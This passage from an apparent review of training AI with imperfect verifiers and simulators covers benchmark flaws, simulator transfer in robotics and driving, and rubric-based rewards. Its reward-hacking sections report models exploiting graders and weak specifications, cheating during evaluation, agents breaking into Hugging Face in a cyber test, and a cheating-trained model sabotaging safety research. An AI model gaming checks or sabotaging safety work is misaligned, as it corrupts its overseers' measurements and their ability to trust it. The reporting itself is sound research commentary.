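The 59.4 per cent doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose problems that its model often failed. But it amounts to about 82 problems, so at least about 16 per cent of the 500 are flawed. Epoch AI had estimated 5 to 10 per cent.

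A test that rejects good solutions can also reward memorization. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from their descriptions. In its reasoning on one of them, the model recalled a parameter name from the software's later release notes, and the hidden tests required that parameter. A programmer who had never seen the original fix would probably have failed.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing it too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that AI agents, with a researcher making the final judgement, marked 27.4 per cent of the 731 public tasks as broken, and experienced engineers marked 34.1 per cent. *SWE-bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, puts the share of unsolvable tasks, a narrower category than broken ones, at 15 to 24 per cent.

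The best models had reached 80.3 per cent on these tasks. If between 27 and 34 per cent are broken, at least 8 to 14 points of that score must come from broken tasks. Some broken tasks have tests so thin that an incomplete fix passes. The engineers named this the main fault in 9.4 per cent of the benchmark, and the agents in 4.1 per cent. On the other broken tasks, models may have guessed or remembered what the tests required. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied existing fixes instead of writing their own.

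#### Would maintainers accept the code?

Even a sound test may check only part of what people want. Software maintainers also want readable code with documentation and its own tests. METR, which evaluates AI models, has twice compared test results with this fuller standard.

In METR's *Research Update* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two open-source projects and passed the original programmers' tests 38 per cent of the time. METR's staff reviewed 15 of its solutions, including four that passed, and judged that none was ready to use. All four lacked adequate tests of their own and three had poor documentation, faults that the original tests did not measure. The code still had value. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to finish a solution that passed, compared with 1.3 hours for the original programmers to do an average task from scratch.

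METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) is larger and used real maintainers. A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a project's code. Four maintainers reviewed 296 changes written by five AI models, without knowing who or what had written them. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, and approved only 68 per cent of those. METR used this figure to adjust for how strict and inconsistent the reviewers were. Even after the adjustment, maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI changes that passed the tests. The models' average score was 24 points lower by the maintainers' standard than by the tests.

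The maintainers rejected some changes over style, but others because they didn't fix the bug or broke something else. Unlike human programmers, the models had no chance to respond to comments, and METR thinks better instructions might solve many of the problems. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the gap may be smaller today. METR found only weak evidence that the maintainers' scores were rising more slowly than the test scores.

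The maintainers also reviewed changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found a wrongly rejected change in only one issue. This doesn't necessarily contradict OpenAI's audit, which counted tests that could reject a working solution. METR counted failed solutions that a maintainer would have accepted, and a solution that fails an unfair test may also have faults of its own.

### Tasks that nobody can complete

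Developers increasingly use AI to generate practice environments, which adds another source of error. In *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had a language model write 500 imitation websites, including shops, banks and government services, with 6,842 tasks. Only 48.6 per cent of the tasks could be completed. A shop might have no working link to its checkout page, or the instructions might name a product missing from its database.

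An impossible task teaches a model nothing under GRPO, so a developer would waste about half of the attempts on a collection like this.

The researchers then had programs and language models look for faults and repair them. Three rounds raised the share of feasible tasks to 90.7 per cent, and the complete method reached 94.8 per cent. People who tried the tasks succeeded 36.9 per cent of the time before the repairs and 91.4 per cent after. Simple automatic rules raised the share of feasible tasks only to 53.2 per cent, and people succeeded less often on those websites than on the originals.

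The repairs also helped training. A small web agent succeeded on 58.7 per cent of held-out tasks after training with the full method, but on only 38.5 per cent after training without the check that each task was possible. The agent had fewer than 10 million parameters, so the benefit for a large language model could be quite different.

### What a proof checker guarantees

A proof checker such as Lean comes closest to a verifier that never accepts a wrong answer. But it guarantees only that the proof establishes the stated claim. Suppose a developer wants a program that sorts a list and asks for a proof that the output is in increasing order. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies this, and the proof is valid. If the developer adds that the output must be as long as the input, the program can return a list of zeros. The statement matches what the developer meant once it also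 requires the output to contain the same numbers as the input, each the same number of times.

Tan saw this happen in the first Dafny run, in which the model learned to exploit weak specifications instead of writing the intended programs.

Mathematical statements can be faulty too. Gupta and Joshi report that Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman audited five collections of formal problems, found 4,833 possible faults and proved 398 of them by machine. Some statements were impossible to prove. Others were vacuous, meaning true for a trivial reason, such as a claim about every whole number that is both greater than 5 and less than 3.

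Keles argues in a blog post on the limits of verifiability that a perfect prover doesn't supply good theorems. Stating them formally takes skilled labour. Tan notes that a team of expert mathematicians spent a month writing one key theorem of the Liquid Tensor Experiment in Lean.

This burden is easy to accept for a single open problem, because people have to check only one statement. It is much harder to accept for everyday software, where a full statement of what a program should do can be long and users may not agree on it.

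### Reward hacking in current models

The most capable models hack rewards too, though at very different rates. Thaman measured how often 13 frontier models exploited weaknesses in programs that graded their use of software tools. The rates ranged from 0 to 22.3 per cent, according to Gupta and Joshi. At least one model therefore had a rate of 0, which suggests that capability doesn't inevitably lead to hacking. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says that automated monitoring of GPT-5's reasoning detected many cases of cheating during its evaluation, but doesn't give a rate. In August 2026, METR reported that the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face during a cyber evaluation seemed to be mainly trying to understand how the scorer worked.

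Hacking can pass from one model to another through training data. Khalifa and colleagues, whose work is also described in Gupta and Joshi's review, trained six models to imitate solutions, only 1.2 per cent of which contained hacking. Two of the models then began to hack within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their real performance collapsed. The other four hacked little or not at all.

There is also evidence that learning to hack can lead to quite different behaviour. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a model that had learned to cheat in coding environments also became more likely to sabotage safety research, which its training had never rewarded. The researchers had first given the model documents describing ways to cheat, so the experiment shows that this can happen, but not how often it happens in ordinary training.

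### Repairing the verifier

The simplest remedy is to add tests, preferably ones the model can't see. Liu, Xia and colleagues gave HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, 80 times as many tests. According to Gupta and Joshi, measured pass rates fell by up to 19 to 29 per cent, so many of the programs that had passed were wrong.

Repairing the worst tests can be cheap. Rajan repaired 9 of 11 exploitable programming tasks for $3.60. In one collection, repairing 18 faulty test suites removed about half of the false acceptances that an audit had predicted. Thaman cut the exploit rate from 6.5 to 0.8 per cent by making the grading programs harder to manipulate, without lowering the models' success at the real tasks. But repairs can also introduce false rejections. When a language model wrote the new tests, 61.9 per cent of them were defective and rejected the known correct solution.

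A second verifier can catch some of the first one's mistakes. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) describes an appeals system in which a small language model rechecks answers that a rule-based program rejected. TinyV, a similar system, improved results by 2.6 to 2.8 points and made each training step 6 per cent longer. Appeals can only reverse rejections, so they can't catch tricks that the program already accepts. Adding more model judges helps less than one might expect, because they tend to make the same mistakes. Kohli found that nine leading judges provided about as much information as two independent ones.

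Egashira and colleagues also tried using an error-free verifier on some training steps. Using it on every tenth step got a stalled model learning again, but preventing a complete collapse required using it on every second step. Even then, the model kept producing the trigger that fooled the other verifier.

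## When the simulator differs from the world or the task cannot be repeated

AlphaZero practised the exact game it later played against Stockfish, but a robot trained in software practises only an approximation of its job. For robots, the argument therefore also needs its fifth premise, that the simulator matches the world. No simulator of a physical task matches perfectly, yet some robots have learned skills in software that worked on real hardware. Learners can therefore tolerate some simulator errors, and the argument depends on which ones.

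### How small errors grow

Suppose a simulator predicts where a rolling marble will be a moment later, and each prediction adds 1 millimetre of error. The errors from earlier steps carry over too, and they may shrink or grow. If each step multiplies the old error by L, the total error after T steps is

error = ε × (L^T − 1) / (L − 1)

where ε is the error that each step adds. If L is exactly 1, the total is ε × T.

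| Steps | L = 0.9 | L = 1 | L = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.5 mm | 10 mm | 16 mm |
| 50 | 10 mm | 50 mm | 1.2 m |
| 100 | 10 mm | 100 mm | 138 m |

The L = 0.9 column is like a marble in a bowl, where the sides keep pushing it back towards the bottom. In the last column, the marble is on top of an upturned bowl, and a tiny difference at the top decides which side it rolls down. A prediction with 138 metres of error is useless, even though no marble would end up that far away.

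A robot can often keep its errors small by checking where its hand or wheels actually are and correcting course, so a rough simulator can be good enough for skills that involve constant correction. It is less useful for a long plan that nobody can adjust along the way. Even when a simulator only has to look realistic, its quality gets harder to keep stable the longer a simulation runs, as Waymo (2026), Alphabet's self-driving car company, acknowledges in its announcement of a new driving simulator.

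Just as a model can exploit a faulty verifier, it can also find strategies that score well only because the simulator is wrong. More practice makes the simulator's top score less trustworthy, because the model tries more strategies and is more likely to find one that the simulator greatly overrates. Suppose 100 strategies would do equally well in reality, and the simulator's score for each is off by a random amount, with a standard deviation of one point. The top-scoring strategy will look about 2.5 points better than it is. With 10,000 strategies, the gap is about 3.9 points.

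In a hide-and-seek experiment that OpenAI published in 2019, the seekers found an error of this kind. The simulator let an agent move while holding a box and did not check that the agent was standing on the floor. Seekers learned to climb onto boxes and ride them over the hiders' walls, which a real robot could not do.

### Domain randomisation and the Rubik's Cube hand

Developers can make such errors harder to exploit by training a model in thousands of slightly different simulators. This is domain randomisation. OpenAI used an automatic version of it in 2019 to train a robot hand to solve a Rubik's Cube:

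1. List: engineers list physical quantities that the simulator may have wrong, such as the cube's size, the friction of the fingers and the delay between a command and a movement.
2. Start: each quantity begins with a single value.
3. Practise: for every attempt, a program draws a value for each quantity from its current range, and the model practises with those values.
4. Test: on some attempts, the program sets one quantity to the edge of its range.
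5. Adjust: if the model does well at that edge, the program moves the edge outwards. If it does badly, the program moves the edge inwards.

Training then looks for the model π that maximises

E[J(π, ξ)]

where ξ is one set of physical values, J is the model's average reward in a simulator with those values, and E is the average over all the sets. A trick that works only at one level of friction earns little on average. The model also had a memory, so it could adapt during an attempt. If the cube slipped on the first turn, it could handle the second one differently.

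The model practised in simulation for the equivalent of about 13,000 years. It learned only the finger movements, while a conventional algorithm worked out which faces to turn. On the physical hand, it solved 20 per cent of the hardest scrambles, which need 26 face turns, and 60 per cent of those that need 15. These rates are rough because OpenAI ran only ten trials of its best version. The cube also contained sensors that measured how far each face had turned.

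The overall success rate can be low even when the hand rarely fails at any single step. The hardest scrambles took 43 steps, including flips of the whole cube. A hand that succeeded at each step 96.3 per cent of the time, independently, would finish 20 per cent of the time. The best version completed about 27 steps on average, compared with about two for a version that OpenAI trained with fixed ranges chosen by people. Widening the ranges automatically, along with much more training, therefore made a large difference.

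But the program can vary only the properties that engineers have listed. If a real robot finger has a worn tendon and the simulator has no setting for wear, the model gets no practice with it except by luck. Ranges that are too wide make the model overly cautious, like a driver who takes every bend slowly because he can't tell whether the road is dry or icy.

### Drone racing

Drones that fly that cautiously lose races, so Elia Kaufmann and colleagues at the University of Zurich and Intel measured their simulator's errors and corrected them. *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (*Nature*, 2023) describes Swift, a drone that races using only its own camera, motion sensors and computer. Swift first trained in simulation for about 50 minutes on one desktop computer. The team then flew it around the real track while an external camera system recorded its exact position.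 They used the differences between predicted and real flight to fit two corrections, one for errors in the drone's estimate of its own position and one for errors in the simulated forces. Swift then trained further in the corrected simulator.

| Opponent | Races | Won by Swift |
|---|---|---|
| Alex Vanover, former Drone Racing League world champion | 9 | 5 |
| Thomas Bitmatta, two-time MultiGP world cup champion | 7 | 4 |
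| Marvin Schaepper, three-time Swiss champion | 9 | 6 |

Swift also set the fastest time, about half a second faster than the best human time. That is better evidence of its speed than its 15 wins in 25 races, since a fair coin would come up heads at least 15 times in 25 flips about one time in five. Of its ten losses, four came from hitting the opponent, four from hitting a gate and only two from being slower.

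Swift was trained for this one track and these conditions. A change in lighting could disrupt its camera system, and it had not learned to recover from a crash, as human pilots sometimes can. Even so, a short training run in an approximate simulator and a little real data were enough for it to match champions at a fast physical task.

### Robots in 2026

Walking has also transferred well. In 2022 a four-legged robot from ETH Zurich, with a controller trained in simulation, finished an hour-long Alpine hike in about the time that signs recommend for people. Walking mostly involves the ground and the robot's own body, which engineers can measure. But housework also involves towels, cables and half-full bags, which bend in ways that are hard to simulate.

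General-purpose robots still depend mainly on imitation. Vedder's *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda* describes robotics after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 as "science rich and data poor", because the field has nothing like the stock of text on the internet. Most laboratories train robots to copy people and then correct them when they go wrong, but the results are not reliable enough. According to Vedder, Astra could carry out basic tasks with robots it had not specifically trained on. It had learned from first-person videos of people and recordings of people operating robots by remote control, so real recordings seem to have contributed more to this advance than simulators did.

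Vedder nonetheless expects the next stage to rely on simulators. Developers would record real scenes, rebuild them in ordinary physics software, train the robot's policy there with reinforcement learning, and load it back onto the robot. He has "a high degree of confidence" in this plan, but the research has yet to be done.

### Lee's argument that simulators need real data first

Both Swift's corrections and Vedder's plan start with measurements of the real world. The journalist Timothy B. Lee argues in Understanding AI's *Why I'm skeptical simulation can enable superintelligence* that this is unavoidable. A reader, Isaac King, had suggested to him that the physical world follows simple rules, as chess does, so an AI system could simulate it and learn from the results. Lee accepts this for simple mechanical tasks like the Rubik's Cube. For harder tasks, he argues, developers must collect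 a lot of real data before they can build an accurate simulator, and collecting it is slow and laborious for an AI system too.

One of his examples is driving. By 2021 Waymo's software had driven 20 million miles on real roads and 20 billion in simulation. Waymo could check the simulator against the real miles. But a police officer directing traffic is hard to simulate, because what the officer does next depends on what he is thinking.

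War is another example. If China's leaders wanted an AI system to plan an invasion of Taiwan, the simulator would need accurate information about where Taiwan's troops are, what secret weapons its allies have, the state of morale, and whether American voters would support intervention. No system can derive these facts from physics, and China can't hold practice invasions to learn them.

The last example is a rocket, which can fail because someone orders a part that can't stand the cold, because fuel sloshes in a tank, or because the launch checklist is missing a step. Lee thinks anyone who understood these dangers well enough to put them in a simulator could simply avoid them.

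The rocket example supports Lee's argument less than the other two do. Software that computes how liquids move can reveal dangerous sloshing even if no engineer thought to look for it, because sloshing follows from the laws of physics. It can't reveal the missing checklist step, because an office mistake caused that. Lee's argument is strongest where failures come from people or from facts nobody has collected.

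### What has happened to Waymo since

Lee probably wrote the essay in late 2023 or early 2024. He mentions covering a comparison of Waymo's crash rates with human drivers' a week earlier, and The Washington Times (2024) dates a Waymo report based on just over 7 million miles to late 2023. Lee thought then that Waymo's cars crashed less than the average driver but were still worse in some ways. Unusual traffic confused them, they had trouble with directions from police officers and firefighters, and they did not carry passengers on freeways without a human driver.

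By Waymo's count, the crash record now covers far more driving, with 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* reports more than 4,000 cars in 15 American cities.

| Comparison with human drivers, per mile | Source | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes serious enough to report to police | Insurance Institute for Highway Safety | 68% fewer |
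| Crashes with injuries | Insurance Institute for Highway Safety | 81% fewer |
| Crashes with injuries | Waymo | 82% fewer |
| Crashes with serious injuries or deaths | Waymo | 95% fewer |

IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (July 2026) is an independent study from an institute funded by American insurers. It used data from about 50 million miles of driving from 2021 to 2024. Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) reports that Waymo had 76 per cent fewer crashes than human drivers in Phoenix and 35 per cent fewer in San Francisco. In Austin, Waymo's crash rate was slightly higher than that of human drivers, but the sample was small.

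Critics in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) object that the human average includes old cars and distracted drivers, so part of the difference in accidents may come from automatic emergency braking instead of better driving software. This is a fair objection to calling the software superhuman, but it matters less to pedestrians, who benefit whichever part of the car prevents the crash.

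Waymo's cars still have trouble in unusual traffic. Holt (2026), in *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*, reports that Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in late 2025 but paused them in May 2026, after several cars had driven into sections closed for construction. SFist's *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* (2026) quotes a passenger whose car "blasted through cones". According to *Waymo merges back onto Phoenix freeways after software fix*, the company improved how its cars handled construction zones through software changes, simulation and further testing, and began returning to freeways on 29 July. Liberal.gr's *Waymo* adds that federal agencies have investigated how the cars behave around school buses, and that police or firefighters sometimes have to move stalled cars.

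Lee's doubts about Waymo's driving now look mistaken on crash rates, but his explanation has held up fairly well. Waymo's driverless mileage grew nearly fortyfold between the late-2023 report and June 2026, so its progress doesn't show that simulation can replace real driving. The construction-zone failures also fit his explanation, since they appeared on real roads before Waymo used its simulator to help fix them.

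### Simulators that learn from data

Lee's opponents can accept that a simulator needs real data and still think a system can learn a lot in simulation. In the comments at Understanding AI, a reader who appears to be King agrees that even a superintelligence would need outside data, but he expects it to get much more out of that data than human engineers do.

One way to do this is to train a simulator on recordings. Waymo's new simulator, the Waymo World Model, is built on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model trained on a huge and varied set of videos. Waymo adapted it to produce what a car's cameras and lidar (a laser sensor that measures distance) would record. Engineers can change the weather, add other vehicles or replay a real drive with the car making a different choice. They can also simulate events that Waymo's cars have never encountered, such as a tornado or an elephant in the road.

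This partly answers Lee, because the elephant data came from other people's videos rather than Waymo's cars. But a simulated video can look right even when the elephant behaves as no real one would. Waymo's announcement includes many examples but no measurement of how closely the simulated events match real ones or how many crashes the extra practice prevents.

Weather forecasting provides better evidence, since anyone can compare a forecast with the weather that follows. GraphCast, which Google DeepMind published in 2023, was trained on about four decades of weather records. It produces a ten-day forecast in under a minute and beat the leading conventional model on 90 per cent of 1,380 measures. Its forecasts still become less accurate with each day ahead, because small errors in the estimate of today's weather grow.

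Hassabis and Manyika discuss a much broader conjecture. Hassabis suggests that maybe most natural systems can be simulated or learned by a classical (non-quantum) computer. He points to AlphaFold and to Veo 3, a video model that learned how liquids flow and shadows fall from a few billion videos. AlphaFold 3 predicts how pairs of molecules interact. He would like to go on to model chains of interactions, then a yeast cell, and eventually a whole organism. Biologists could explore ideas in the simulated cell, perhaps orders of magnitude faster than in a laboratory.

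Even this plan uses the laboratory to check the results. Proteins are also a favourable case, because biologists had already published many structures to learn from and an isolated protein, unlike a person, doesn't change its behaviour when someone predicts it. Walczak, in *Demis Hassabis Is Wrong About Computability*, thinks a simulator can predict pedestrians for the next five seconds but can't predict how the public will respond over months to a new product or a new joke. Hassabis's conjecture is about natural systems, so both claims may be right, but companies and elections are mostly the kind of system Walczak describes.

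### Computational irreducibility

Wolfram, in *Can AI Solve Science?*, argues that some systems resist prediction even when their rules are simple and fully known. One of his favourites, rule 30, is a row of black and white cells that changes in steps. Write a black cell as 1 and a white cell as 0. A cell becomes 1 if its left neighbour is 1 and both the cell itself and its right neighbour are 0, or if the left neighbour is 0 and at least one of the other two is 1. Starting from a single black cell, the first three rows are

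00100
01110
11001

The pattern soon becomes so irregular that nobody knows a general shortcut for finding, say, the middle cell of the millionth row. Wolfram uses the term "computational irreducibility" for this apparent need to work through every step.

Wolfram also trained a neural network with about 800,000 parameters on 32 million examples of a similar system. The network was given the first half of each pattern and predicted the rest. It predicted simple behaviour well and complicated behaviour badly, and once it made a small mistake, the rest of the prediction got worse. He acknowledges that 32 million is a tiny share of the possible starting rows, and that longer training might have produced further sudden improvements. The network is also very small by current standards, so the experiment illustrates his principle more than it tests it.

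A computer can simulate an irreducible system step by step but can't skip the steps, which limits how much practice a learner can get. If a faithful simulation of a cell ran slower than the cell itself, a learner could practise faster in a laboratory.

Wolfram's principle is compatible with Hassabis's conjecture for many useful questions. Wolfram accepts that irreducible systems always contain "pockets" of behaviour that are easy to predict, and that science has mostly worked in these pockets. Nobody can say in advance how many questions in medicine or engineering fall inside them. Wolfram's conclusion that AI can't solve all of science depends on his proposed principle that every natural process is a computation of the same kind, which he has not proved.

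### The "big world" objection

Sutton, whose early essay argued that verification is the key to AI, is even more doubtful about simulators that people build. In *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, a Sequoia Capital podcast interview, he and his former student Khurram Javed defend the big world hypothesis, which holds that the world is far more complex than any agent in it, partly because it contains many other agents. Any simulator is therefore a small world by comparison. Sutton calls reliance on synthetic data "a big mistake" and says a simulator will get things wrong, such as the wear in a robot's motors and the thoughts of an investor across the table.

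The interviewer, Sonya Huang, said that newer self-driving companies had reportedly trained mainly in simulation, with good results. Javed asked how many engineers it had taken. He assumes that they built a simulator, trained in it, found that the real car behaved differently, fixed the simulator and tried again. In his view, this method works, but only for problems important enough to justify a team of engineers.

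Swift shows that the team can be small when the task is narrow. But Javed's description of the process fits Swift well, since people compared the real flights with the simulated ones and made the corrections. He and Sutton still want an agent to use a simulator, but one that it learns from experience and keeps correcting. They have founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn continually. Their objection doesn't apply to AlphaProof, because a proof checker doesn't imitate anything outside itself.

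### Tasks that nobody can replay

A developer could avoid simulators by letting a system practise in the real world. Patel, the podcast interviewer, argues in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (June 2026) that this often fails even when success is easy to check. He says a task must also be "grindable", meaning that many copies of a model can attempt it in parallel from the same starting point.

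Patel's main example is computer use. It is easy to check whether an agent has ordered the right item from a shop, yet he thought progress was strangely slow compared with coding. A thousand agents can each work on an identical copy of a software project, but they can't all go through the checkout at Amazon, because Amazon would detect and block them. Patel mentions other causes, including a shortage of good visual training data and the number of tokens video takes, about a million an hour.

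GRPO scores attempts at a task against each other, so they all need to start from the same state. Suppose eight agents try to buy the last blue jumper in a shop, and one succeeds while seven find it sold out. The update would reinforce whatever the successful agent did, though the others may have done nothing wrong. A developer can still learn from live attempts by averaging over many more of them, but each one takes time, and some cost money.

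#### Copies of websites

Patel expected AI to get much better at using computers once AI systems could write faithful copies of common applications. CUA-Gym's collection of imitation applications is an early test of this idea. After training on part of this collection, the larger model did about as well on OSWorld-Verified as people did on the original OSWorld benchmark, where they scored 72.4 per cent. The two versions differ, but the result suggests that a shortage of places to practise was partly responsible for the slow progress Patel described.

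Practice on copied websites depends on the fifth premise again, because an imitation shop may have no fraud checks, pop-up windows or jumpers that sell out. CUA-Gym's small gains on WebArena show some transfer to unfamiliar sites, but those sites are also copies that researchers run on their own computers, so the gains don't show how much the practice helps on the live web.

#### Trials, elections and companies

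For many other tasks, nobody can build a faithful simulator. Patel asks how a developer would train a model to win court cases, run a profitable business or help a candidate win an election. The verdict, the accounts and the vote count are fairly clear, but each takes months or years to arrive. Nobody can rerun an election with one speech changed to see whether the speech mattered. The next election has different voters and rivals, who may have learned from the last one.

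Suppose a new campaign strategy raises a candidate's chance of winning from 50 to 55 per cent, which would be a large advantage. By the usual statistical standards, detecting the difference from wins and losses alone would take about 1,560 elections with the strategy and as many without it. The United States holds 435 House of Representatives elections every two years, so even if every contest took part, the test would need more than seven rounds, or about 14 years.

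A campaign can learn faster from opinion polls and from testing messages on small groups of voters. But these don't directly measure whether the campaign achieves its goal, so relying on them weakens the fourth premise. People become good at politics and business without thousands of identical attempts, so these tasks can be learned. Patel concludes that AI systems will need to learn much more from each experience than current training allows.

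#### Medical outcomes

When a medical treatment takes five years to show its effect, researchers can test many treatments at once, but in 20 years they can complete only four rounds of tests in which each round builds on the last. They are therefore strongly tempted to measure something that changes sooner, such as blood pressure or the size of a tumour, and they often do.

Irregular heartbeats after a heart attack predict a higher risk of death, so doctors in the 1980s prescribed drugs that suppressed them. When the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested two of these drugs, 63 of the 755 patients who took them died, compared with 26 of the 743 who took a placebo. A system rewarded for regular heartbeats would have learned to prescribe these drugs even though they increased the risk of death.

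Old medical records let a model learn from millions of outcomes without waiting for new results. But each record contains the result of only one treatment choice, and doctors tend to give the strongest treatments to the sickest patients. A model could easily infer, wrongly, that the strongest treatments cause death. Statistical methods can correct for differences between patients only if the records include them.

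#### Automated laboratories

Chemistry experiments are easier to repeat, because a fresh sample restores the starting state. In 2020 a team at the University of Liverpool used a mobile robot to search for a mixture that makes hydrogen from water when light shines on it. The robot ran 688 experiments in eight days, using earlier results to choose each batch, and found a mixture about six times as active as those it started with. In early 2026 OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that GPT-5, connected to an automated laboratory, had cut the cost of making a protein by 40 per cent after testing more than 36,000 reaction mixtures.

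Both searches had a number that instruments could measure reliably. Results from the A-Lab in Berkeley, California, were harder to verify. In 2023 its developers reported that it had made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days. Other chemists re-examined the data and argued that the lab had not discovered any new materials, because its software had misread X-ray measurements and some of the compounds were already known.

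Automated laboratories make real experiments repeatable, but the experiments are still slow and expensive compared with games. AlphaZero, for example, played 688 games of chess in about half a second.

#### Practice in a self-built simulator

Patel also suggests a more speculative answer he calls dreaming, in which a model would use a little real experience to write its own practice environments and then train in them at length. EfficientZero, a 2021 game-playing program, did this for Atari games. With two hours of real play per game, it beat the average score of human testers with similar practice on most measures, because it played many simulated continuations for each real move. Astra did something related when it wrote a simulator for an unfamiliar maze game in ARC-AGI-3.

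An Atari game shows nearly everything that matters on one screen and repeats its events every few minutes. A new company might face one lawsuit or one banking crisis in ten years, so a model would have little experience to use in simulating the next one. AI companies are betting instead that skills learned on repeatable tasks will carry over to work like running a company.

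## Tasks with no cheap or agreed verifier

An election takes years to repeat, but it ends with a vote count. Many other tasks, such as writing essays or planning lawsuits, produce no ready-made number to train a model on. A developer who wants a model to improve at these tasks can build a substitute verifier or hope that skills from checkable tasks carry over.

### Why some tasks are hard to check

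People disagree about what makes an essay good, and more computing power can't settle the disagreement. A developer could train a model on average marks, but averages favour work that nobody minds. If four readers give one essay 10, 10, 2 and 2 out of 10 and all give another 7, the second has the higher average, although half the readers much prefer the first.

Lawyers may agree more often about a legal strategy, but their opinions are expensive. DeepSeek-R1-Zero made 5.3 million attempts in training. If a senior lawyer charged 500 dollars to assess one plan, assessing that many would cost about 2.7 billion dollars.

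Claims about every possible case are hard to check even when everyone agrees on what they mean. For example, "This program has no security holes" is a claim about every input the program could receive. One bad input disproves it, but proving it by testing would take an impractical number of inputs. A function that takes two 32-bit numbers has about 1.8 × 10^19 possible inputs, and testing them all at a billion per second would take 585 years.

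### A task that is easier to do than to check

The belief that checking is easier than doing comes in large part from the P versus NP question. That question can't show how common easily checked problems are, because NP contains only problems whose solutions are quick to check.

It is trivial to write a program that eventually stops, such as one that prints "hello" and ends. Checking whether somebody else's program eventually stops can be extremely hard, and in 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can do it correctly in every case. If such a checker existed, a programmer could write a program that runs the checker on its own code and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts, so the checker would be wrong about that program.

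For some very short programs, no one knows whether they ever stop. For example, a program can go through the even numbers above 2 and stop when it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. It stops only if Goldbach's conjecture is false, and mathematicians have been trying to settle that conjecture since 1742.

One objection is that this comparison is unfair, because the writer can pick one easy program while the checker has to handle all of them. Someone who asks for a program that stops can reject any program that doesn't obviously stop, or ask for a proof that it does. Someone who wants a pile of sand over six inches high can ask for a taller pile instead of measuring one that is 6.0000001 inches high. Similarly, many websites accept a few simple formatting commands from users instead of raw HTML, because it is hard to confirm that a piece of HTML is harmless.

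This reply works when easy cases are enough. But a reviewer who rejects everything that isn't obviously right will reject some of the best work, such as a legal strategy that wins because nobody had thought of it. The reviewer can also be fooled by code that looks obviously safe but hides a flaw. This is especially dangerous in training, which favours whatever the reviewer accepts.

A second reply is that a security hole may be hard to find but is usually easy to confirm once someone points it out. One AI system could therefore search for flaws in another's work, and people would only have to check its reports.

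A search that finds no flaws is hard to interpret, because the work may be sound or the search may be too weak. If each search has an independent 30 per cent chance of finding a particular flaw, ten searches have only about a 3 per cent chance of missing it. But if the searcher can't detect that kind of flaw, even a thousand searches will miss it. There may also be flaws that people can't recognise even when these are pointed out. It is hard to know how common such flaws are, since people would rarely notice one.

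### Turning a rubric into a reward

Most substitute verifiers use a language model as a judge. In the simplest version, the developer shows the judge a question and an answer and asks for a mark from 1 to 10. A rubric splits this vague request into specific yes-or-no questions. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, trained a model with 7 billion parameters on medical and scientific questions in this way:

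1. Rubric: a stronger language model reads a question and a reference answer, then lists the criteria that a good answer should meet, usually seven or eight.
2. Weights: an essential criterion counts 1.0, an important one 0.7 and an optional one 0.3. Avoiding a common pitfall counts 0.9.
3. Attempts: the model in training writes 16 answers to the question.
4. Judgement: GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, decides which criteria each answer meets.
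5. Update: a program turns these decisions into a reward for each answer, and GRPO compares the 16 rewards.

The reward is

r = Σ wⱼcⱼ / Σ wⱼ

where wⱼ is the weight of criterion j, and cⱼ is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not.

One of the questions is how much sodium bicarbonate a 65-kilogram patient with dangerously acidic blood should receive in the first four hours. A standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents, but the reference answer is only about 150, because correcting the acidity too fast is risky. The rubric has two essential criteria, three important ones, one optional one and one pitfall, with a total weight of 5.3. An answer of the full 780 could harm the patient. If it applies the formula correctly and uses the patient's data accurately, it still meets one essential and one important criterion and scores 1.7/5.3, or 0.32.

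Gunjal and colleagues also tried giving the judge the whole rubric and asking for a single overall mark. This worked better than the weighted sum. The table compares this method with other kinds of reward on 1,000 conversations from HealthBench, a medical benchmark with criteria written by physicians. The models had trained on 3,500 other HealthBench conversations.

| What the judge used during training | HealthBench score |
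|---|---|
| The question and answer only | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric that physicians wrote | 34.8% |
| A rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |

A rubric helped a great deal even without a reference answer, and adding the reference answer gained about four points. The importance labels seem to have mattered little, since in a separate comparison a model trained without them scored 38.8 per cent and one trained with them scored 37.2.

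Some of the improvement may come from learning to write answers that GPT-4o-mini scores highly, because GPT-4o-mini also judged the final HealthBench answers. The researchers tested their science model on GPQA Diamond, a set of multiple-choice questions, which provides a more independent check. Compared with training on a judge's score alone, training with rubrics improved the GPQA score by 7 per cent in relative terms and the HealthBench score by up to 31 per cent.

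Gunjal and colleagues also measured how well judges track human preferences. They took answers that medical practitioners had approved, made a worse copy of each, and counted how often a judge scored the approved answer higher. Rubrics made judges of every size more accurate and helped the smallest ones most. Rubrics that a model wrote without a reference answer were less reliable. This test shows only that a judge can detect damage to a good answer, not that it would choose between two good answers as a doctor would.

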